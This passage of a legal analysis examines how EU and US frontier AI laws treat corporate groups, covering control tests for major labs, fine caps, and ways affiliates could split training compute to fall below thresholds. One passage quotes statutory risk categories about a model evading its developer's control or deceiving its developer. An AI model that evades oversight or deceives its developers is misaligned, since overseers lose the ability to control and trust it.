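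Under EU competition law, being treated as one economic unit can help a company group or hurt it. In *Viho* (1996), the Court of Justice held that the ban on cartels didn't apply to arrangements between a parent and subsidiaries with no real autonomy, since they formed one economic unit. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), it confirmed that a parent owning all of a subsidiary's shares is presumed to exercise decisive influence over it. Unless the parent can rebut this presumption, the Commission may hold it liable for the subsidiary's infringement. Under *Sumal* (2021), a cartel victim can also sue a subsidiary over its parent's conduct if the two form one economic unit and the subsidiary's business is connected with the infringement.

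H owns its three subsidiaries outright, so the four companies are almost certainly one undertaking. If the Act placed its duties on undertakings, it would hardly matter which of them trained the model. But treating the group as one undertaking could weaken the Act, because by the logic of *Viho*, L's licence to P might be an internal matter and not a supply.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, brought company groups into the Act's supervision rules in July 2026. The Commission's AI Office now exclusively supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same provider, or by "providers forming part of the same undertaking". If one company in a group makes the model and another makes the app, one authority can examine both. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and some uses in the courts.

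The Omnibus doesn't define an undertaking, although the competition-law meaning is the obvious candidate. It also doesn't change who counts as a provider or the 10^25 threshold. Its wording suggests that a provider is a single company, because it allows one undertaking to contain several providers. That makes it harder to argue that H's whole group is the provider, even though the Act's definition ends with the vague phrase "other body".

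A firm's group also affects whether it counts as small under EU law. A 2003 Commission recommendation defines a small or medium-sized enterprise as one with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A firm must add the full figures of its linked enterprises, which are broadly the companies it controls, those that control it and their other subsidiaries. Control can mean a majority of the votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or a dominant influence under a contract. The firm must also add a proportionate share of the figures of its partner enterprises, where the stake is at least 25 percent but does not give control.

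The Omnibus wrote this definition into the Act, together with one for slightly larger firms called small mid-caps. It also lets small and medium-sized firms simplify parts of their quality management for high-risk systems, but only if they have no partner or linked enterprises. A lab with 50 researchers and a rich parent company therefore can't claim concessions meant for small firms. EU legislators thus have a tested method for measuring the size of a whole group, but in the Act they have used it to decide which firms qualify for these concessions, not who must make a model safe.

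### Whose turnover limits the fine

The same question arises with penalties. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to "3 % of their annual total worldwide turnover" or €15 million, whichever is higher. "Their" refers to the providers. L sells nothing, so if it is the provider and only its own turnover counts, the most it can be fined is €15 million.

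The wider reading would change little for H's group, because three percent of $600 million is $18 million, which is close to €15 million. For a lab whose parent has sales of $400 billion, it would raise the maximum from €15 million to about $12 billion.

The Act's general penalty article, Article 99, is worded differently: it sets some fines as a percentage of worldwide turnover "if the offender is an undertaking" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). With the word "undertaking", the Commission would have a good argument for counting the whole group. In *ILVA* (2025), a case about a Danish furniture chain that belonged to a larger group, the Court of Justice read the same word in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in its competition-law sense, so the maximum fine depended on the turnover of the entire economic unit.

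The Commission could argue that Article 101 should work the same way. Its fines have to be dissuasive, and €15 million is a small part of the cost of a frontier model. It would also be strange if makers of the most powerful models faced lighter penalties than makers of recruitment software. But the legislature wrote "undertaking" in Article 99 and left it out of Article 101, and courts are reluctant to extend a penalty beyond its wording. The AI Act also has no equivalent of the GDPR recital that expressly refers to the competition rules. The narrow reading is probably the stronger one, at least until the Court rules on it.

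The European Commission's July 2026 procedural rules did not settle the point. They refer to fining "a specific provider" and do not mention group turnover or parent companies' liability. Yet under the same rules, the Commission is to consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources when it assesses whether an outside expert is independent enough to evaluate a model.

Even if a fine were based on the group's turnover, the group might not have to pay it. *ILVA* concerned the size of the fine, and *Akzo Nobel* concerned who is liable for it. Article 101 has no clause that makes H responsible for L's fine, so the Commission might be able to collect only from L. But the Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and in urgent cases it can keep the model off the market before opening proceedings. P would then have nothing to sell in Europe,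 which would give H a good reason to pay.

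## Which AI companies count as under common control

Under the American state laws, whether a rich company's revenue counts towards a lab's size depends on control, which those laws don't define. The missing definition matters because nobody owns half of OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX (which now owns the lab xAI), but at each of them someone can choose most of the directors.

### Tests a court could borrow

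A court would probably start with securities law, because the state laws took their definition of an affiliate from it. When a legislature copies a phrase from another field, American judges often assume that it meant to copy the settled meaning too. The Securities and Exchange Commission defines control as "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a company, whether through votes, a contract or some other means. California's Corporations Code uses nearly the same words, as does the cybersecurity regulation of New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the state's AI office.

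This test sets no percentage threshold. A court has to look at who picks the directors, who can dismiss the managers and whose wishes the company follows in practice, and two courts could disagree about the same company.

Some laws add a numerical threshold to make the answer more predictable. New York's insurance law, which the same department administers, presumes control at 10 percent of the votes. It also says that neither being an officer or director nor having a commercial contract for goods or non-management services is alone enough for control, which would matter for AI companies. Delaware, the legal home of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, has a much higher threshold in its rules on shareholder lawsuits over conflicts of interest. Since 2025, a shareholder without a majority of the votes or the right to choose the board counts as a controller under those rules only if it has at least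 a third of the votes and real managerial authority.

Bank law has the most detailed test. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company controls a bank if it has 25 percent or more of any class of voting shares or controls the election of most of the directors. It also controls the bank if the Federal Reserve finds, after offering a hearing, that it has a controlling influence over management or policies. In 2020 the Fed turned decades of informal advice about controlling influence into presumptions that a company can try to rebut.

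Under the Fed's presumptions of control, an investor with more votes may have fewer other ties to the company. The Fed presumes control if an investor has 5 to 10 percent of the votes and its business with the company makes up at least 10 percent of the company's revenue or expenses. The limit on business falls to 5 percent for an investor with 10 to 15 percent of the votes, and to 2 percent for one with 15 to 25 percent. The Fed also presumes control if an investor has at least 5 percent of the votes and one of its executives is the company's chief executive. Shares without votes also count once an investor holds a third of the total equity.

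Accountants need a test of control to decide which companies belong in a parent's consolidated accounts. Under American rules, control normally means holding a majority of the votes. Where votes don't govern a company, control belongs to whoever directs the activities that most affect its results and stands to gain or lose significantly from them. The international standard, IFRS 10, gives the example of an investor with 48 percent of the votes in a company with thousands of other shareholders, each holding at most 1 percent. The investor has control because the others are too scattered to outvote it.

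### The Commerce Department's 50 percent rule

The Commerce Department has a simpler test, but it has suspended that test for most of the time since issuing it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with certain goods. The list used to cover a listed company's branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, unless they were listed too. The Bureau explained in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that listed companies could set up new foreign companies to get around the controls, and that it had to keep issuing rules to add more affiliates.

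This regulation, known as the Affiliates Rule, extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed entities directly or indirectly own a stake of at least 50 percent. The Bureau adds up the stakes of all listed owners. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a chip importer and another owns 25 percent, the rule covers the importer. A large minority stake or a shared director is only a red flag that obliges the exporter to look more closely. The Treasury has long used the same test for sanctions, so most exporters already know how to apply it.

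The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and applied for six weeks. The US government then suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced in September that the truce would run to the same date, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China extended some of its own suspensions on 9 November, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). For now, the list covers a subsidiary only if the subsidiary is itself listed.

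In the same month, Commerce adopted a different group test for renting out chips. Since 19 November, a data centre may need a licence for its advanced chips if it uses them to provide significant computing power to a company whose "ultimate parent company" is headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese for this purpose.

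The new rule covers computing power but not access to finished American models. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military. The think tank suggests expanding the Affiliates Rule. Ending the rule's suspension alone would not be enough, because the rule doesn't apply to companies on that list.

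A test based on ownership suits exporters, who have to check many foreign customers and can't investigate who controls each one. It would work much less well for the frontier AI laws, because several leading labs have separated ownership from control.

### Google, DeepSeek and Elon Musk's companies

Google DeepMind is the easiest case. Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain department in 2023. Alphabet owns the whole business, so it controls Google DeepMind under every test. The British company earns most of its income from research for other Alphabet companies, but Alphabet's sales would make it a large developer even if a regulator ignored those internal payments.

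The Chinese lab DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its research. Liang Wenfeng founded the lab and co-founded the fund, and in May 2024 he held about 84 percent of DeepSeek through intermediate companies. If Liang also controls High-Flyer, as most accounts suggest, the lab and the fund are sister companies, even if neither owns a stake in the other.

Elon Musk's AI lab, xAI, merged with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. SpaceX went public in June. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten, and Musk held 12.3 percent of Class A and 93.6 percent of Class B when SpaceX filed to go public (investingLive, 2026). That gave him 85.1 percent of the votes, and SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, that he could elect the entire board. Yet Musk held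 only 48.4 percent of the shares on 30 June, according to *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. SpaceX therefore wouldn't count as his company under a strict 50 percent ownership rule.

It is harder to say whether Tesla is under common control with SpaceX, and so an affiliate of xAI. Musk is Tesla's chief executive but had just under 20 percent of its shares in June, 金融界 reported, and Tesla has no class of shares with extra votes. Under a majority test, he clearly does not control Tesla. New York's insurance test presumes control because his stake exceeds 10 percent. The Fed would presume control if the same stake belonged to a company whose own executive ran Tesla.

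Delaware law on corporate control has changed over time. In 2024 the state's Court of Chancery found that Musk, who then held a 21.9 percent stake, had controlled Tesla in the negotiations over his own pay. The state's Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025 without deciding whether he had control, and the new one-third threshold would now exclude a stake of this size. Tesla has meanwhile moved its legal home to Texas.

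Under the securities test, the best evidence for control would be that Tesla's directors rarely resist Musk. Tesla could reply that its other shareholders have four-fifths of the votes and could replace the board. It could also point out that SpaceX's charter lets Musk run businesses that compete with SpaceX (Fortune, 2026), a clause that a group under one direction would not usually need.

A merger between Tesla and SpaceX would settle whether they count as under common control. The boards of both companies formed special committees in October to explore one, according to *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026).

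### Labs under a nonprofit or a trust

OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 percent of the operating company, OpenAI Group, while Microsoft had about 27 percent and employees and other investors had the rest. The foundation also got the right to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and remove them at any time. It therefore has control under the bank test and almost certainly under the securities test.

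The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors. Most of them also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. Unless one person can dictate the foundation board's decisions, the chain of control ends with the foundation, and OpenAI Group's only affiliates are the foundation and any companies that either of them controls.

Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), has two plausible controllers. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders, has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

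Each holds its power through one special share with no right to profits. The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together, these ordinary shares make up roughly a tenth of the company, based on the article's figures.

Unless most of the founders agree on how to vote, the votes of their special share are split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. So control of the company could change without anyone buying or selling a share.

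The bank test covers this case because it allows two bodies to control one company in different ways. The trust chooses most of the board, and the Founder LLC has far more than 25 percent of the votes. Securities law also recognises shared control. Under a rule that required a single majority owner, no one would count as controlling the company.

The structure also exposes a weakness in the ownership statements that New York and Illinois will require. Anthropic is now publicly traded, so its statement only has to name beneficial owners of at least 50 percent. If regulators measure ownership by economic interest, the statement may list nobody, even though the trust and the founders have most of the power. If they count votes, it should at least list the Founder LLC.

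### Investors that also supply the chips

Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it much of its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives their projected stakes after the listing and a private share sale, though the final figures may differ. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, mentions a 12 percent cap on Amazon's stake. That is lower than the projected 14.7 percent, perhaps because the contract and the prospectus measure the stake differently.

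Both companies hold Class N shares, which generally have no votes. If the same stakes carried votes, each investor would be in the 10 to 15 percent band, where the Fed presumes control if the investor does business with the company worth at least 5 percent of a company's revenue or expenses. A main supplier of computing power to an AI lab would almost certainly exceed 5 percent. For nonvoting shares, the relevant limit is a third of total equity, and the two investors together hold only 28.4 percent.

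Class N shares generally gain votes when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Bank supervisors usually don't count these votes as the seller's if the sale meets certain conditions.

The case for treating Amazon or Google as a controller would therefore have to rest on influence. In its filing, Anthropic described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". EconoTimes reported that sales through cloud providers' marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Rijo found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets.

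A supplier that can raise prices or withhold money has considerable bargaining power, but that doesn't mean it controls its customer. SpaceX has a contract worth $1.25 billion a month to supply Anthropic with computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), but that wouldn't by itself make the two companies affiliates. The answer might change if a supplier could veto Anthropic's training runs, choose its managers or decide which models it released.

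Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI was just above the Fed's 25 percent threshold, but OpenAI has issued more shares since. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Once investors have paid in the full amount, a holder that bought none of the new shares would drop from 27 to about 23.5 percent.

That alone would hardly help Microsoft under the 2020 presumptions, because OpenAI spends far more than 2 percent of its budget on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's better argument is that the foundation appoints all the directors. If Microsoft's shares carry no vote on directors or on OpenAI's main policies, the Fed might class them as non-voting, and the limit would then be a third of the equity. In its accounts, Microsoft treats OpenAI as a company over which it has significant influence but not control.

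The table shows how the tests apply to these cases. Bank holding company law covers only companies, so the table treats Musk and Liang as if they were companies.

| Possible controller and company | Stake | Over half the votes | At least half the equity | Bank test | Power to direct management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet and Google DeepMind | All shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liang and DeepSeek | About 84% (May 2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
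| Musk and SpaceX, including xAI | 48.4% of shares, over 85% of votes (June 2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Musk and Tesla | Just under 20% (June 2026) | No | No | Presumed | Disputable |
| OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group | About 26% (October 2025) | For directors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Founder LLC and Anthropic | One special share (November 2026) | On most matters | No | Yes | Probably, shared |
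| Long-Term Benefit Trust and Anthropic | One special share (November 2026) | For most directors | No | Yes | Probably, shared |
| Microsoft and OpenAI Group | About 27% (October 2025) | No | No | Depends on its voting rights | Probably not |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.7%, non-voting (projected, November 2026) | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.7%, non-voting (projected, November 2026) | No | No | No | Probably not |

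The tests give the same result for wholly owned labs and for small non-voting stakes. The ownership test differs from the others because it misses Musk's control of SpaceX and every controller of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Hiring the team without buying the company

A technology company can also obtain most of a lab's value without gaining control of it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of the AI lab Inflection, along with most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection remained a separate company with its own shareholders, so Microsoft didn't become its affiliate under any of the ordinary tests of control. Google made a similar deal with the coding company Windsurf in 2025.

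Suppose a lab with $40 million in yearly revenue has trained a model with 1.2×10^26 operations, and a technology giant then licenses the model without buying the lab. The lab is still the frontier developer because it "has trained" the model. Holding a licence doesn't make the giant a developer. The lab must keep reporting incidents, even if the people who understand the model now work elsewhere. If the giant had bought the lab outright, the giant's revenue would have made the lab a large developer.

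If the lab records $600 million from the licence fee as revenue in one calendar year, it exceeds the $500 million threshold on its own and becomes a large developer the next year, when it may have almost no staff. It could stop being a large developer a year later.

Merger law can be more flexible about deals in which one company takes on another's team. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could review Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection as a merger, because the team and its know-how together amounted to a business. It then cleared the deal. Under the AI laws' definition of an affiliate, a regulator has no comparable way to treat a departing team as part of the company it left.

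Some deals combine hiring with a large stake. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive. The shares reportedly carry no votes. Scale would not count as Meta's affiliate under the Affiliates Rule's 50 percent test, because the stake is one percentage point too small. The Fed would probably presume control, because the stake is well above a third of the equity.

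Nothing suggests that any of these companies structured a deal to avoid a frontier AI law. Microsoft's deal with Inflection came before California's law, and avoiding a full merger review is a more likely motive than avoiding a safety framework.

### What control changes for the $500 million test

For the best-known labs, common control currently makes little difference to the size test. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is 34 times the yearly threshold, so Anthropic would count as large without any affiliates. SpaceX, including xAI and X, had $18.67 billion in revenue in 2025, Axios reported, so adding Tesla's sales would not change the result.

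Control matters for labs that sell little or nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, planned from the start to release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence. Suppose a lab like this trains a frontier model and has an investor with $50 billion in sales. If the investor holds 60 percent of the votes, it is an affiliate under every voting test, and the lab counts as large. If it holds 49 percent of the equity in non-voting shares, it has control under the Fed's presumptions but may or may not have control under the securities test. If it holds 14 percent of the equity and no votes, it is very unlikely to be an affiliate, and the lab would only have to publish basic model reports and report incidents.

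If five rich companies each own 20 percent of the lab and none of them directs it, none is an affiliate. Reaching 10^26 operations on the 30,000 chips described earlier takes about 96 days. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $140 million, which such investors could easily afford. Their lab would still count as a small developer under the size test.

DeepSeek shows how much an affiliate's type of business can matter. A hedge fund's revenue consists of its fees, not the money it manages. Suppose a fund with $10 billion under management charges 1 percent a year plus a fifth of its profits. It earns $100 million in fixed fees and needs a 20 percent return to earn another $400 million, so a lab under common control with it could be large after a good year and small after a bad one. (DeepSeek-V3, the lab's main model at the end of 2024, took only about 3×10^24 operations,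 far below the American threshold.)

The state laws also leave the timing of control unclear. They count what the developer and its affiliates collectively earned in the previous calendar year, but don't specify whether the companies had to be affiliates during that year. In August, 金融界 reported that SpaceX had just completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding agents. If a rich company buys a developer that has already trained a frontier model, a regulator could reasonably count the buyer's revenue from the previous year as soon as the purchase is complete, since the test is meant to measure the resources behind the developer. The developer could reply that the two companies earned nothing "collectively" before they were affiliated, and that it should have until January to prepare.

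## Dividing training compute between affiliates

The model that the research lab L and the chip company C train together is a frontier model in all three states and would be one under the federal bill. All four texts count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so C's work brings the total to 1.2×10^26 operations. But the duties fall on frontier developers, and on a literal reading of the California and New York definitions, this model has no frontier developer.

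### The words "has used"

The problem is that a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power. California's enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Senate's text both use this wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scope as identical, apart from a few qualifiers in New York's, such as an exemption for academic research at accredited colleges.

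L started the training but used only 8×10^25 operations. C trained the model past the threshold but used only 4×10^25. Neither used enough to meet the condition about use, and the parent H and the seller P trained nothing. As a result, no company in the group has to publish a model report or report an incident, and P's $600 million in revenue is not counted.

L could even deny having trained a frontier model, because the pretrained model it made was below the threshold. The counting rule covers modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which suggests that the pretrained and finished models are separate models.

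The condition about use is probably deliberate. Suppose a graduate student downloads an open-weight model that took 2×10^26 operations to train and adjusts it over a weekend on a single chip. The adjusted model is a frontier model because its total includes the original training run. Without the condition, the student would be a frontier developer. The condition protects people who make small changes to companies' models, and it happens to protect C as well.

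Illinois has no such clause. Its enacted law defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. C trained a frontier model, and the computing power behind that model meets the specifications. L may qualify too, since it initiated the training. If either company qualifies, P's revenue counts and that company is a large frontier developer. The federal bill's definition is almost the same.

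| Text | L, with 8×10^25 operations | C, with 4×10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Not a developer, unless C's work counts as L's use | Not a developer |
| Illinois and the federal bill | Possibly a developer, because it began the training | Possibly a developer, because it trained the model past the threshold |

The broad reading of Illinois's law again catches the graduate student. A court could spare the student by taking "using" to mean the person's own computing, but C would then escape too. C also has an argument from the statute's wording. A frontier model is by definition one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the phrase about computing power is redundant unless it describes what the person used, and courts try not to treat statutory words as redundant. Davis Wright Tremaine adds some support by describing the core obligations in the three states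 as apparently "intentionally harmonized". A judge might hesitate to read Illinois's law more broadly than the two laws it was modeled on because of one missing clause.

The same ambiguity matters more in the federal bill because the compute definition alone now determines whether a developer is covered. An online commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, explains that a previous draft relied only on revenue thresholds, so a well-funded lab with no sales could train frontier models without any obligations. The bill as introduced closes that gap by setting no revenue floor in its lowest tier.

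The U.S. House of Representatives' text also has a smaller flaw. It counts computing for any "other substantial modification", but defines that term as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as the release of its weights, which isn't a form of training. C's work still counts because the bill lists reinforcement learning separately, but the bill's treatment of techniques such as merging the weights of two models is less clear.

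### Arguments against the literal reading

A regulator would probably start with the word "use". A lab that rents chips from a cloud company uses the chips' computing power even though it doesn't own them. If L wrote the training code and chose the tasks, and C only carried out L's instructions, L arguably used all 1.2×10^26 operations. L has a better case that it didn't use them all if C's staff designed the reinforcement learning and could have stopped it. The answer would depend on contracts and working practices that the group controls and outsiders rarely see.

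The words "intends to use" make the original plan important. If L meant to do all the training itself, it was a frontier developer from the first day, and deciding later to give the last third to C may not change that. If H's group planned the division in advance, L can argue that it never intended to use more than 8×10^25 operations. A group that planned the split therefore has a better textual argument than one that improvised it, although planning looks more like evasion. Compute budgets and chip reservations from before the run would be the natural evidence of what L intended.

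Other parts of the laws seem to assume that every frontier model has a frontier developer. One catastrophic risk they list is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and one kind of safety incident involves a model that deceives its frontier developer. Neither provision makes much sense for a model that has no frontier developer. New York and Illinois also count a group of persons "acting in concert" as a person, which might cover L and C together.

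The purpose of California's law is less clear. The legislature found that legislation should alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". It hardly had H's group in mind. But it also found that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The yearly review of definitions is meant to cover developers "who are themselves at the frontier", which again suggests that training a frontier model isn't always enough to qualify.

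The bill's history also supports a narrow reading. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments made to address opponents' concerns raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. A judge who extended "has used" to a whole group would come close to exercising the power that legislators took from the attorney general.

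New York's regulator could also argue that a penalty clause covers P, but the argument is weak. The clause applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, and P deploys the model. However, the clause refers to statements required by the section, which requires them only from large frontier developers. The law also never defines "large frontier model".

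H's group would probably lose in court if L had directed the whole project, but it might well win if C's contribution was truly separate. No court has yet interpreted the clause, and no company is known to have divided a training run to rely on it. Even if the group won, one of C's engineers could still report an accident to the state, because New York's incident reporting system is open to the public, but nobody would be required to report it.

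### Training in successive stages

L and C trained their model one after the other. A group could also split one training run across several companies' clusters, use one company's model to train another's, or have one company rent chips to another.

| Method | What counts towards the model in the US texts | Who trained the model | Cost to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive stages | Every stage | Unclear, since each company did a part | Very little |
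| One run on several companies' clusters | The whole run | Probably all who took part | Almost nothing in one building, more over long distances |
| Distillation | The student's own training, but probably not the teacher's | The student's developer | Computing for the teacher, and usually a weaker product |
| Chip rental | The whole run | The customer | Nothing |

Affiliates can train a model in successive stages with little engineering. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, and the records needed to resume training take up several times more. Sister companies could copy all of this within hours, or leave it in place and change who has access. The finished model performs as well as if one company had trained it.

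The number of companies limits how far this can go. Suppose that each of n companies uses at most the threshold amount T. Then

total compute ≤ n × T

and a model that takes 5×10^26 operations needs at least five companies. H's model needs two. If the Department of Commerce used its proposed power to raise the federal threshold to 2×10^26, three companies could train the larger model. It costs little to register a company, so the limit is practical rather than absolute. But five sister companies that train the same weights in turn would look contrived to any court, and under the broad reading of Illinois's law, every company that worked on the model after it passed 10^26 would be a frontier developer.

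California's vetoed SB 1047 partly addressed this problem. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the bill's final version also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. C's 4×10^25 operations would exceed that figure, but the clause still wouldn't apply to C because L's model was too small to be a covered model. The clause would have applied only later in a chain, once the starting model was itself over the threshold.

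Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a more general solution. They define a developer as the entity that undertakes the creation of a model, which can include several legal entities in formal partnership. They chose this definition partly to stop companies from dividing development by passing a partly trained model from one to the next. L and C would be one developer if they had an agreement to build the model together.

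Casper and colleagues would not count the compute behind models that anyone can download, because it is often impossible to determine. They recognize that a developer could exploit this by publishing its own partly trained model and then continuing to train it, so they suggest still counting anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months. The state laws have no such exemption, but the condition about use has a similar effect. If L published its pretrained weights, C's position would be much closer to the graduate student's. But L's competitors could also download the weights, which would be a serious disadvantage for L to accept just to avoid a safety report.

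### One run on several clusters

In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips each process different text and combine their updates to the model's weights after every step. This requires very fast connections, so developers used to keep a run in one building. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had eight groups of chips train separate copies of a model for hundreds of steps before combining the changes. The result matched fully synchronised training with 500 times less communication, though the largest model had only about 400 million weights.

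The start-up Prime Intellect tested a related method at a larger scale. Its *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using machines across three continents. Thirty independent providers contributed computing power, and the chips spent 83 to 96 percent of the time computing rather than waiting for data. By the formula given earlier, the run took about 6×10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. The run shows that companies can share training over the ordinary internet, but it was too small to show that they could train a frontier model that way.

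Sister companies don't need the methods developed in research on distributed training, which deal with distance between machines. H could assign half the racks in one data centre to C and the other half to a new company without rewiring them. The legal question is who owns and operates the machines.

If L's staff ran a single program across both halves, L would have used all the compute, much as if it had rented the chips. To divide the compute between them, each company would have to operate its own half and contribute its own changes to the weights. Both would then have directly trained the frontier model, so neither could claim to have made only an earlier one. In California and New York, they could rely only on the condition about use.

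Reinforcement learning is easier to divide because much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks rather than updating its weights. Contributors around the world generated the attempts for INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's 2025 model with 32 billion weights. The US texts count computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes generating the attempts. But a company that did only that could still deny that it had trained a model.

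### Using one model to teach another

Distilling a student model from a larger teacher is the most effective way to keep compute out of the count. The US texts count compute from the original training run and from modifications to a preceding model. A student with new weights is not a modification of its teacher, so the teacher's training probably doesn't count toward the student's total. The US texts don't mention synthetic training data, although the EU's guidelines do.

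The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, as published by the State Senate, set a threshold of 10^26 operations and a compute cost of $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million, but the 2026 rewrite dropped that clause.

How much a group gains depends on the teacher's size. If L trains a teacher with 4×10^26 operations, L is a frontier developer, and P's revenue makes L a large one. L must publish a framework and report on risks from using the teacher internally. But if P trains a student with 5×10^25 operations and sells it, neither company has to publish a model report about the product customers use. If the teacher takes no more than 10^26 operations, the group has no duties for either model.

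Companies already distil products from larger unreleased models for ordinary commercial reasons. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which it had distilled from the larger Behemoth while Behemoth was still in training. Meta's figures imply about 5×10^25 training operations for Behemoth and 2×10^24 for Maverick, so counting only Maverick's own training would leave out most of the computing.

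A student model can also learn a lot from fairly little data. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reported fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. One of them, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same starting model, the resulting model solved only 47 percent.

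But *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) found that distillation beats ordinary training when the teacher already exists or will teach many students, and only up to a certain amount of student compute. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, it generally does better to use that compute to train the student directly. A group would therefore seldom train a teacher just to avoid a threshold, and is much more likely to have one already.

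Casper and colleagues would count the compute used for the teacher, discarded experiments and other work integral to a project. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from R1. DeepSeek's reported direct costs for V3, less than $6 million, excluded R1. The omitted cost may have been small, since DeepSeek later said that training R1 from V3's base weights cost about $294,000. With a teacher like Behemoth, the omitted cost would be many times the cost of the student.

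### Renting chips, and the old reporting rule

Renting chips to an affiliate does not divide the compute. If L runs the entire training job on C's machines, L has used 1.2×10^26 operations and is a frontier developer under all four texts. This is reassuring, because keeping the chips in a separate company is probably the most common arrangement in real groups. Cases are harder when C provides more than machines, for example by running the job or choosing the training tasks.

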